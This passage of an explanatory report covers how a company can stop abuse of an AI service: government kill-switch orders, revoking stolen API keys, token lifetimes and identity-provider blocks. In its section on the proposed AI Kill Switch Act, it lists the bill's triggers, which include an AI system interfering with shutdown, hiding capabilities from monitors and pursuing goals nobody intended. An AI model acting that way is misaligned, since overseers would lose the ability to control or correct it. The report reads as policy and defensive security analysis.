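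O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the whole process one clear owner, perhaps a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks around the clock. The invented company should also agree with its clients in advance that it may suspend accounts without notice. Where a client runs its own identity provider, the company needs the name and phone number of someone there who can disable an account at night.

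### Orders from governments

In the United States, a bill before Congress would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the federal government order a shutdown. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on July 23, 2026, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. By October 5 it had gained cosponsors from both parties but had not had a roll-call vote, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it this year, according to his office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

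The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsors' text of July 13, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It applies to companies that make such a system available to others and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. Companies that build products on another firm's model can qualify. To reach the revenue threshold, the invented company would need to earn an average of $2.5 million a year from each of its 200 clients. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

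Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a phrase that echoes the 2023 paper. The framework's measures include slowing the model, disabling a capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

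The power to issue orders is narrower. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
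- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Controlled safety tests don't count. One person's misuse of the support assistant probably wouldn't either, unless it caused damage on that scale or the model itself behaved in one of the other ways.

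The company would have to carry out an order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

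Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, gave experts two months to recommend changes to California law, including a shutdown switch, or "kill switch", that an independent organisation would check regularly, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The order did not require companies to install one. It revived parts of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

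The recommendations followed on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for companies to develop verified plans for shutting down their models and for the state to have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use this power when companies refused to contain a dangerous system. The proposals still need legislation, which state legislators can introduce when they return on December 7.

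Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, as Constantin reports. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. The power applies to a model's availability across the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping one abusive account.

### The case against mandated switches

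A government order may stop far more than officials intend, as the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did in June 2026. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that orders under the Kill Switch Act could interrupt businesses that depend on a model. The bill requires orders to be proportionate, but a mistaken one could remain in force for days while the company waited for an answer. The bill's loss-of-control category is also broad because it has no minimum level of harm.

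Newsom made a related argument when he vetoed California's 2024 bill. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* recounts that he objected to applying stringent standards to even basic functions of AI systems without considering how people used them or how risky they were. A shutdown requirement could have the same fault if it treated a support assistant like a system that controls a power grid.

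Orders may also come too late, because federal officials would first have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult two other parts of government. Meanwhile, the hypothetical account would be sending 18,000 harmful requests an hour. A developer also could not carry out an order on copies of a model that other people had downloaded.

Supporters of the bill reply that companies may not build adequate controls unless the law requires it. A statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when something goes wrong. Competition also gives developers a reason to delay a shutdown, since a company that withdraws its model may lose customers to rivals. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to support responsible shutdown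 decisions.

The action threshold partly supports this argument. Suppose the invented company would bear only 10 of the 50 units of harm from the abusive account, and other people would bear the rest. If the company counted only its own losses, it would wait to block the account until the probability of harm reached 1/11, or about 9%. If it counted everyone's losses, a probability of 2% would justify the block. Officials, by contrast, have an incentive to act too early if the public blames them for a disaster but not for an unnecessary outage. Requiring the company to maintain and test narrow controls would address its incentive to wait without giving officials the power to shut down a whole model. The case for that power is strongest when the possible harm is very large and the company refuses to act.

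## Revoking API keys and other machine credentials

A company should revoke an API key when an outsider may have a copy, since blocking accounts won't stop that person from using it.

Criminals trade in stolen API keys for AI models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, Storm-2139, whose members collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to enter accounts at AI services and resold the access. Some members built the tools, others adapted and sold them, and customers used them to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, alleges that the defendants used stolen API keys to make thousands of harmful images with the Azure OpenAI service. It also links one defendant to what appear to be stolen Google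 keys.

Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access when it discovered the abuse. Microsoft also obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Revocation alone may not stop sellers like these for long, since they can switch to another customer's key.

Theft can be expensive for the key's owner too. The security blog HackingPassion mentions a developer who reported $82,314 in unauthorised charges for Google's Gemini models, run up in 48 hours with one compromised key. Many owners don't revoke leaked keys. Everywan's *88% of leaked AWS keys still work* reports that in August 2026 the company Truffle Security tested 10,616 leaked pairs of AWS credentials, some of them public for years, and found that 88% still worked.

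Suppose, then, that someone has copied the invented company's only provider key and is using it to send 5 harmful requests a second. The company would normally take these steps:

1. Identify the key and everything that uses it.
2. Save the logs.
3. Issue a replacement, if legitimate traffic has to continue.
4. Disable the old key, and delete it later.
5. Revoke any other credentials that someone obtained with it.
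6. Send requests with the old key to confirm that the provider refuses them.

The third and fourth steps can go in either order. In *What to Do If You Inadvertently Expose an AWS Access Key*, Kruse advises customers to check first what the credential can reach. If it can read and change sensitive data, they may want to disable it at once. If it can only read data they meant to publish, they can move their programs to a new credential before disabling the old one.

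Suppose the invented company needs five minutes to install a replacement key. If the old key keeps working meanwhile, the thief sends another 1,500 requests. If the company disables the old key first, 298,500 legitimate requests fail. Installing the replacement before disabling the old key makes sense if the thief is producing spam, but probably not if the key also gives access to files that clients have uploaded.

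### Finding the key and its users

An operator may start with only a string that someone found on a public website. Anthropic's *Update API Key* shows that the record of each key includes its first and last few characters, so the operator can match the string without pasting the whole key into more places. Anthropic's *Admin API* describes how to list an organisation's keys, with each key's expiry date and the identity it acts as. Anthropic customers can divide an account into workspaces, and some keys work in more than one. A list filtered by workspace omits those keys, so the operator should search the full list.

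A key's text may also reveal little about its purpose. Google keys for Maps, for the app platform Firebase and for Gemini can all begin with the same four letters, according to Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*. The operator has to check which services a key can call, because deleting the wrong key could break the company's maps and leave the thief with access to the model.

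Removing the employee who created a key may not disable the key either. On Anthropic's platform, a personal key stops working when its user leaves the organisation, but a key for a service account (an identity for a program) keeps working after its creator leaves, as do most workspace keys.

Logs help the company work out when the theft began and what the thief did. OpenAI's audit logs record when someone creates, changes or deletes a key or a service account, according to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*. AWS warns that its activity log does not record the creation of short-term keys for Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models, because the customer's own computer generates them.

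The company should also tell the provider, which may be able to see traffic that the company can't. OpenAI asks customers to contact its support team right away if they think someone has compromised a key.

### Disabling, deleting, replacing or removing permissions

Disabling a key stops it from working but lets the operator turn it back on. Kruse recommends doing this before deleting anything, in case an unlisted application depends on the key. Replacing a key, or rotating it, gives legitimate programs a new secret, but it stops a thief only if the provider also cancels the old one. The operator can also leave the key in place and remove its permissions, so that the provider still recognises the caller but refuses its requests.

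Providers offer different options for revoking a key. OpenAI's *Admin API Keys* lists commands to create and delete the keys that manage an OpenAI organisation, but none to disable them. Anthropic lets administrators mark a key inactive or archived. Only an inactive key can be recovered, according to docs.rs' *claude-api 0.5.2*, the documentation for a third-party code library. Leon's *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* shows that Google's console has a button for restoring deleted credentials. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes the options for Bedrock's long-term keys.

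| Credential | How to stop it | Can the operator undo this? | How to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI admin key | Delete it | No restore command listed | Create a new key |
| Anthropic key | Mark it inactive or archived | Only if it is inactive | Create a new key in Anthropic's web console |
| Google API key | Delete it | Yes, from the list of deleted credentials | Create a new key |
| AWS Bedrock long-term key | Deactivate, reset or delete it, or deny its use | Yes, if deactivated or denied | Reset it to get a new secret, or create another |
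| Azure key | Regenerate it, or switch off all key access to the resource | Only the switch | Move programs to the resource's second key |

Anthropic's API can deactivate a key but can't create one, so a script that deactivates a key at night could leave the support assistant offline until someone logs in to the console to create a new one. The company can avoid this by creating a spare key in advance. It should store the spare separately from the working key, because a thief could otherwise take both.

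A thief might also try to turn a disabled key back on. At AWS, a Bedrock key can't be used to do this, because changing a key's status requires ordinary AWS credentials. At Anthropic, a personal key that isn't limited to one workspace can manage other keys if its owner has permission to manage them. If an administrator's personal key leaks, the company should disable it before arranging a replacement, then check whether anyone has reactivated an old key.

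Microsoft gives each Azure AI resource two keys so that customers can move their programs to one while regenerating the other. According to its rotation guide, the old version of a regenerated key stops working immediately. But in its guide to disabling key access entirely, Microsoft warns that although the control plane records the change at once, the shared gateway may continue to accept old keys until it refreshes its stored settings. This typically takes a few minutes but can take several hours, and Microsoft tells customers to plan for the delay when they rotate keys as well. Operators should plan for several hours, because a three-hour delay would let the thief in the example send 54,000 requests.

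Switching key access back on can take just as long. If all of a company's programs use keys, switching it off by mistake could therefore cause an outage of several hours, even if someone notices within a minute. Programs that sign in through Entra, Microsoft's identity service, don't use keys and should keep working.

Removing permissions can be more precise. AWS has a separate permission for calling Bedrock with an API key. The operator denies this permission to the IAM user that owns a long-term key, or to the identity that generated a short-term key (IAM is AWS's system for identities and permissions). The user or identity can still do its other work in AWS.

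### Credentials that outlive their parent key

A program can use a long-lived AWS access key to obtain temporary credentials, each with its own expiry time. Kruse points out that rotating the long-lived key does not change that time. A thief who obtained a temporary credential an hour ago may therefore keep access after the company has replaced the key.

Temporary AWS security credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, and 12 hours by default, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. At 5 requests a second, a thief could send 216,000 requests in 12 hours and 648,000 in 36. Bedrock's short-term keys last as long as the AWS session that generated them or 12 hours, whichever is shorter.

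Nobody can cancel a temporary credential once AWS has issued it, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. But AWS checks the credential's permissions on every request, so an operator can make it useless by denying those permissions. A common method is a rule that refuses every credential issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs can sign in again after that time and receive credentials that the rule accepts. The operator also has to disable the key used to obtain the temporary credentials, or anyone who stole it can get new ones too. AWS warns that policy changes may take a few minutes to apply.

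The rule also interrupts everyone else who shares the identity. Programs on AWS often act through a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can take on. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that revoking a role's sessions denies access to everyone with a current session and can make them lose unsaved work. If the invented company's gateway reached Bedrock through one role, all 200 clients would lose access to the assistant until the gateway obtained new credentials.

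AWS does allow a narrower block on a single session. When a session begins, the company can attach a "source identity" to it, such as an employee's email address, which nobody can change afterwards. An operator can then deny one source identity without blocking the others. This only works if the company recorded the identity before the incident.

Bedrock's short-term keys need a similar approach, because AWS can't prevent anyone from generating them. A customer can only deny their use.

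### How long a deleted Google key keeps working

When someone deletes a Google API key, the console shows a message that the key can no longer be used to make requests. Leon, of the security company Aikido, tested this in ten trials over two days. In each trial the researchers created a key, deleted it and then used it to send 3 to 5 requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response.

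The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23. A deletion doesn't reach all of Google's servers at once, so some reject the key within seconds while others still accept it. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Keys for Google's Maps and BigQuery services behaved the same way.

The researchers sent those requests from a home connection on the US East Coast. They then ran five more trials from machines in three of Google's cloud regions, using the same deleted key in all three at once. In the first of these trials, 82% of requests from the eastern United States succeeded during the first minute, compared with 60% from western Europe and 32% from Southeast Asia. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one. Leon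 could not explain the gap from outside Google. Google servers elsewhere may handle requests from a machine in Singapore.

Two other kinds of Google credential stopped working much sooner, a newer type of Gemini key after about one minute and a service-account key after about five seconds. The table applies these delays to the thief in the example. The totals are illustrative and assume that every request succeeds until the delay ends.

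| Credential | Delay after deletion | Most requests at 5 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key, median | About 16 minutes | 4,800 |
| Google API key, longest trial | About 23 minutes | 6,900 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | 300 |
| Service-account key | About 5 seconds | 25 |

The real totals would be lower, because many requests would reach a server that had already learned of the deletion. At a success rate of 49%, about 2,350 of the 4,800 requests would get through, and at 22%, about 1,060. These figures are rough because the success rates and the 16-minute median come from different sets of trials. A thief who responded to refusals by sending more requests could get more through.

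In the previous section's calculation, a 23-minute propagation delay would let through more requests than the 20 minutes it took to notice the abuse. Leon's trials may not have captured the worst case, because the researchers limited their request rate to avoid burdening Google. Leon advises customers to treat deletion as a 30-minute operation and watch the key's traffic throughout. At 5 requests a second, up to 9,000 requests could get through in that time.

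Google's console shows successful requests under the deleted key, but it puts refused requests from every deleted key in the project into one group labelled "UNKNOWN". An investigator can't tell whether the thief is still trying the stolen key or an old program is using a different deleted key. This is a good reason to save the key's traffic records before deleting the key.

Google first closed Leon's report as "won't fix". According to the security company Bitdefender, Google considered the delay intended behaviour and a fix infeasible. Leon objected that faster revocation was possible at the same scale, because Google's newer credentials already had it. On May 22, 2026, Google reopened the report as a P0 bug, its most urgent category. Leon's updated post does not mention a fix, so customers with the older keys should still allow 30 minutes for a revocation to take effect, or switch to a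 credential that can be revoked faster before they need to revoke one.

### When the thief can change permissions

The delay is shorter on AWS, but it can do more damage if the stolen credential has administrator rights. Leon cites research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that an attacker could still use a deleted AWS access key to create new credentials for about four seconds. AWS explains that its control plane shows a permission change immediately, while its data plane takes several seconds or more to reflect it.

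At the example's rate, someone with a key that can only call a model could send 20 more requests in four seconds. Someone with administrator rights could use the same time to reverse the block or create another way in. AWS has since closed part of this gap, so a deactivated access key can no longer be used to create another one.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes a test of the remaining gap. Agavriloae's employer, the security company OFFENSAI, had built a tool that lets companies practice against an automated intruder, and Sonrai tried to contain the tool. Neither disabling the access key nor making the usual changes to the compromised identity's permissions worked, because the tool reversed or evaded each one before it took full effect.

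Sonrai succeeded by setting the block at a higher level, using a service control policy that denied every action by the compromised identity. Large AWS customers often group their accounts into an organisation, run from a management account. The management account can apply a service control policy to limit what everyone in the accounts below it can do, and even an administrator in one of those accounts can't remove it.

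Sonrai sells a product that relies on these policies, so it has an interest in the result, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its test. An intruder can't undo a rule without permission to edit it. A standalone AWS account can't use these policies, and they don't restrict identities in the management account. The invented company should therefore write the policy in advance, keep the management account's credentials away from its everyday systems, and have someone on call who is allowed to apply the policy.

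### Testing with the old key

A block can also have a gap that waiting won't fix. Sonrai Security's *Cracks in the Bedrock* describes a service control policy meant to ban a user from a newer Bedrock endpoint. When a Sonrai researcher tested it in January 2026, AWS refused the user's ordinary signed requests and short-term key, but the same user's long-term key still got an answer from the model. A ban attached directly to the user stopped all three.

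AWS confirmed that it had not fully enforced some of these policies for long-term keys on that endpoint between December 4, 2025, and January 26, 2026. It has fixed the fault and found no affected customers. An operator who tested the ban with any other credential during that period would have concluded that the stolen key no longer worked.

A test of whether a key has been revoked should use that key on every endpoint it could reach. Microsoft tells Azure customers to send a request with the old key and wait for a 401 error before they consider key access fully disabled.

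One refusal proves little if some servers are still accepting the key. Suppose that 5% of requests would succeed, as in one of Leon's trials after a minute. A single test request would then fail 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the operator would need n requests, where

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59. The calculation treats requests as independent, but requests from one machine may keep reaching the same few servers. Testing from several regions for several minutes gives better evidence.

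### Keys that expire on their own

An expiry date limits how long a leaked key keeps working if the leak is forgotten or goes unnoticed. According to Digital Matters' *OpenAI API Key Expiration* (2026), OpenAI added expiry dates for keys in September 2026, along with a maximum lifetime that an organisation can enforce across its projects. AWS (2025) gives administrators similar control over Bedrock keys, including which types people may create.

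These expiry dates do little to limit a theft already under way. At the thief's rate, a key with a week left could be used for about 3 million requests. Expiry dates can also cause outages, because an expired key stops the support assistant just as a revoked one does. The company needs to install each replacement before the old key expires.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an open standard under which every leaked credential would be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". In the example, the thief could send 300 requests in that minute. The standard would not shorten the time before anyone finds the leak, which may be much longer than a minute.

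### When many clients share one key

The invented company's largest problem is that all 200 clients depend on one key. Other shared credentials create the same problem. In October 2026 Railway, which hosts other companies' software, told customers how to replace Google Cloud keys that a security incident may have exposed. EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* reports that disabling the service account behind a key could stop access immediately but would interrupt every program that used the account.

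The company could reduce the damage by dividing its clients among several keys. With k keys carrying equal traffic, revoking one would interrupt about 995/k legitimate requests a second. The table shows the effect of a ten-minute outage in the example.

| Number of keys | Innocent requests interrupted each second | Total in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, shared by all clients | 995 | 597,000 |
| 10, each shared by 20 clients | About 100 | About 60,000 |
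| 200, one for each client | About 5 | About 3,000 |

Two hundred keys are harder to manage than one, because the company has to record which client uses each key and replace them all on time. Separate keys also won't help if a thief breaks into the gateway that stores them, because the company would then have to revoke every key at once. On Azure, each of a resource's two keys gives access to the whole resource, so separating clients would require separate resources.

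A company that keeps the provider's key only on its gateway can get much of the benefit more easily by giving each client its own internal credential.

Separate keys still don't solve the original problem of one abusive account. If the company revoked the key for the abuser's client, it would also cut off that client's other users. Installing a replacement key would restore access for all of them, including the abuser.

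## Blocking one person through the identity provider

The invented company can disable the abusive account at the identity provider without cutting off anyone else. This prevents new sign-ins but may not end the person's existing access, because a signed-in user can hold several credentials, each with its own lifetime.

The application sends the access token with each request. In Entra, the token lasts an hour by default, according to Microsoft. The application may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, without a new sign-in. Many browser applications instead keep their own session, recorded in a cookie. Entra can't revoke that session, and the application may not send the user back to Entra until the session ends.

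Disabling the account makes the refresh token useless, because Entra checks the account before it issues another access token. The current access token usually keeps working until it expires. It contains the user's identity, permissions and expiry time, digitally signed by the issuer. A service can check the signature without contacting Entra, so it can still accept the token after the account is disabled. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, reports that access can continue for up to 90 minutes, because Entra's access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes in practice.

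Suppose the abusive user sends 5 harmful requests a second using a one-hour token, and an administrator disables the account 10 minutes after the token is issued. The token works for another 50 minutes, which allows up to 15,000 more requests. If the gateway also checks a list of blocked accounts that it refreshes every 30 seconds, at most 150 get through. If the assistant relies on its own 24-hour session cookie and nobody ends that session, the total could reach 429,000.

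### Disabling the account and ending its sessions

In an emergency, Microsoft tells administrators to disable the account, revoke its refresh tokens and disable the user's registered devices. Revoking the tokens also invalidates Microsoft's own session cookies in the user's browser. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in June 2026 Microsoft added instructions for doing the first two steps in the Entra admin centre. The administrator clears "Account enabled" on the user's page, saves the change and selects "Revoke sessions". Earlier instructions gave only typed commands, which are still better for blocking many accounts at once.

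Disabling an administrator's account requires a more powerful role than disabling an ordinary user's, so someone on call should hold that role. Some companies keep accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory system, and copy them to Entra. They should disable the account in both places and reset its Active Directory password twice. The second reset reduces the risk of an intruder signing in with a stolen hash, a scrambled form of the old password.

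### Shorter lifetimes, revocation requests and live checks

Issuing tokens that expire sooner would narrow the gap. According to an older answer on Microsoft's support forum, the shortest lifetime Entra customers can set is ten minutes. With that lifetime, the abusive user could send at most 3,000 requests after the block, and about 1,500 on average if the block came at a random moment. But every user would need a new token six times as often, and an outage at the identity provider would start locking people out within minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

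Another option is to cancel the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application can do this under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access. The application sends the token to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it. Issuers that follow RFC 7009 must support this for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens.

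The standard is mainly for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and it has drawbacks in an emergency. The application needs the token itself, so an operator who knows only the account's name can't use this method. The issuer also returns the same success code for a cancelled token and for a string that was never valid, so a copying mistake can look like a successful block. Even a correct request may not block the user, because it goes only to the issuer. A service that checks self-contained tokens itself will keep accepting the cancelled one.

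*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a way for a service to check with the issuer whether a token is still active. If the invented company did this for every request, a cancelled token would fail the next time someone used it. But the company would have to make 1,000 checks a second and decide whether to accept or reject requests when the issuer didn't respond. Reusing each result for 30 seconds would reduce the load but let a cancelled token work for up to 30 seconds more.

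Entra supports neither standard, according to ERNW. Microsoft says live checks are too expensive and don't scale because every call needs an extra round trip.

### A deny list at the gateway

A deny list gives much of the benefit of a live check with less overhead. The gateway keeps the list in memory and, after verifying a token's signature, checks whether the user is on it. The list should identify the account by a permanent ID, because a list of tokens would miss any new token the person obtained. Each entry must stay on the list until someone has disabled the account and its last token has expired.

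The hypothetical company can use a deny list to block a user even when a client runs its own identity provider and nobody at the client can be reached. This works only if each request carries the user's identity. Answers already in progress may still finish.

Cloudflare sells a gateway called Access that checks users before they reach a company's applications. Cloudflare's *Session management* explains that an administrator can revoke one person's sessions across all those applications, but the person can start a new session if their identity provider account is still active. Cloudflare therefore tells administrators to disable the account first. When users log themselves out, which also revokes their sessions, Access stops accepting their old tokens within 20 to 30 seconds. Access does not control sessions that outside products issue themselves.

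After an administrator revokes a person's session, single sign-on can let that person back in without asking for a password. Pomerium's *Revoke and Block* describes a fix that the company added to its gateway after feedback from business customers. Administrators can now put the person on a deny list when they revoke the session.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft addresses this gap with continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies participating services of important account events, such as a disabled or deleted account, a changed password, revoked refresh tokens or a detected high risk that someone has compromised the account. The next time the service receives the user's token, it refuses it, even if the token hasn't expired. The application must then request a new token from Entra, which won't issue one for a disabled account.

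Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes, enough for 4,500 requests in the example. ERNW tested four services three times with each documented type of event, sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint Online and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to 5 minutes, even after a password reset, while Microsoft Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three trials are too few to establish a reliable maximum.

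Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own resources and found that only 33, or about 4.5%, supported the system. Applications also choose whether to request a token that works with the system, and some of Microsoft's own applications often don't. Someone who has stolen a refresh token can therefore avoid the system by requesting an ordinary access token, unless Entra has tied the refresh token to a device.

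Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that Microsoft extended coverage to Power Platform in August 2026, but concludes that coverage is much narrower than many administrators probably assume. In the site's small organisation, only 38 sign-ins over 30 days used the special tokens, across three applications.

These tokens can also last longer, up to 28 hours, because Microsoft expects its notifications to end them when necessary. If a notification never arrived, a user blocked ten minutes after receiving a 28-hour token could send another 501,000 requests. Only 7 of the 33 resources in ERNW's sample issued the longer tokens. Administrators can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting any sign-in frequency in their access policy.

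The invented company can't connect its assistant to this system, because Microsoft offers no public interface for other companies' services. A client could get some indirect protection by sending its traffic through Microsoft's Global Secure Access network. The system also doesn't cover guest accounts, which organisations often give to contractors.

### Signals between different companies' systems

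Open standards could eventually give other companies' products the same kind of warning. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved three in September 2025. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems send security events to each other. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which Microsoft's system is based on, covers changes to a session, and the third standard covers changes to an account's security, such as a stolen password. The foundation names Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

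Products that adopt the standards may still need work to operate together. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), a profile meant to help with this entered its final review in July 2026. In September the working group decided to revise it and restart the review.

Okta, a large identity provider, offers a feature called Universal Logout, which ends a user's sessions in other companies' applications. Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists full support for Slack, Salesforce, Zoom and Google Workspace, among others, but does not list ChatGPT or Claude. For Microsoft 365, the feature revokes only refresh tokens, so access tokens keep working until they expire. Okta's *Configure Universal Logout for supported apps* explains that other applications can join if they support the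 Global Token Revocation specification. If the invented company supported it, clients that use Okta could themselves end an employee's session in the assistant.

### Removing someone from an AI product

Many business products support SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which lets a company's directory create and remove accounts in other software. Removal can be slow because directories often send changes on a schedule. Entra usually sends them every 20 to 40 minutes, and in the example a 40-minute wait would let through 12,000 requests.

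The table compares several products. Its sources are OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ*, Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning*, LangChain's *Azure Entra ID SCIM User Deprovisioning*, Grammarly's *Deprovisioned user accounts are not removed from the subscription*, and other help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Product | Ways to remove a person | Documented delay | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
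| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | SCIM or manual removal | 30–40 minutes with most directories; immediate with Okta or by hand | SCIM may add back someone removed by hand |
| OpenAI API Platform | SCIM on certain billing plans | Same SCIM schedule | Removal from ChatGPT doesn't carry over |
| Claude Enterprise and Claude Console | SCIM or manual removal | Up to 40 minutes from Entra | SCIM skips the Primary Owner |
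| Claude for Government | Deactivation | Immediate | A request in progress may finish after a remote sign-out |
| LangSmith, a tool for building AI applications | SCIM | Not stated | Leaving a group doesn't disable the account |
| Grammarly | SCIM | Up to an hour | The person may keep access meanwhile |

Disabling someone in the directory may leave them assigned to OpenAI's ChatGPT, and a later sync can then restore the account. Customers can't force a sync. In an emergency, an administrator could remove the person from the workspace by hand, which takes effect immediately, and then remove the ChatGPT assignment in the directory so that the next sync doesn't undo the removal.

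Anthropic also offers just-in-time provisioning, which creates a Claude account when someone first signs in but doesn't automatically remove it when that person is removed from the directory. The person can't sign in again but remains a member. According to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?*, a web session lasts 28 days and renews with use, so anyone already signed in may be able to keep using Claude until an administrator removes their membership. Business customers can set a maximum session length, but the shortest option is one day, according to *Configuring session security settings*.

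Turning off one application isn't enough either. In its guide to Claude for Government, Anthropic warns that the switches for products such as Claude Desktop "are not a security boundary" and tells administrators to deactivate the account.

Administrators should also check the product's member list afterwards. In *Claude AI*, a January 2026 post on a Microsoft support forum, Feist (2026) reported that Entra could add people to Claude but got an error when it tried to remove them. One report doesn't show how common the fault was, but an administrator who looked only at Entra's user list could have missed it.

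### Requests that no longer identify the person

Blocking someone at the identity provider works only if their requests still depend on that identity. Requests sent through a service account that many users share don't depend on it, unless each request also carries the user's signed identity.

Credentials that a person created before the block may still work. Anthropic lists authorisation tokens for Claude Code, its coding tool, on a separate settings page where the user can delete them. A 2021 version of GitHub's documentation warned that tokens could still open an organisation's code after the owner had lost access at the identity provider, unless an administrator or SCIM removed them. Stitchflow, which sells account-management software, says that removing someone from a ChatGPT workspace doesn't affect API keys under the person's own OpenAI account. The organisation needs to find and revoke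 those keys separately.

Background agents are harder to stop because they can work for hours after the user has left. An agent may hold a refresh token or use a service account that doesn't name the user. At the invented company, each queued job should record the account that started it, and the gateway should check the deny list before every call the job makes to a model. If the gateway checked only when the job began, an agent the abusive user started at minute 9 could continue long after the block at minute 10.

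Some sign-ins bypass the company's identity provider. OpenAI's *Getting started with identity and provisioning in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that a customer can enable single sign-on without enforcing it, so members can still use a password or a Google, Microsoft or Apple account. Even when the customer enforces it, members with an email address outside the company's verified domains can use these methods. To block someone who can sign in this way, an administrator has to remove their workspace membership as well as disable them in the company directory.

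Employees can also have personal ChatGPT accounts, which single sign-on doesn't affect if the person isn't a member of the company's workspace. The employer may be able to block the website on its own devices and network, but only OpenAI can ban the account.

### Banning people from a public service

A public AI service often has no employer or client to vouch for its users. It can ban an account, but the person may open another with a new email address. Suppose a ban takes D minutes and opening the next account takes O minutes. If the person sends r harmful requests a second whenever an account is available, the average rate over time is

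r × D / (D + O)

If a person sends 5 requests a second, and the service takes 30 minutes to ban each account while the person takes 5 minutes to open a new one, they still average about 4.3 requests a second. If the service detects abuse within one minute and a new account takes 30 minutes to open, the average falls to about 0.16. Faster detection and slower registration therefore work well together, but slower registration also inconveniences every honest new user.

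The service can try to connect the accounts by looking for a shared payment method, phone number, device or pattern of use. Banning any of these can also block other people, since a family may share a payment card and a library computer may have hundreds of users. Network addresses are even less reliable because, as Microsoft warns, cloud-based proxies can give unrelated customers the same address. If the abuser is using a stolen card or account, the ban may block the victim of the theft.

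The service should therefore treat a shared card or device as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. Several weak signs together can justify a stronger response, such as requiring a new account's owner to verify their identity before using the most capable models. The service should collect only the identifying information it needs, because a permanent record of everyone's devices creates privacy risks for people who have done nothing wrong.

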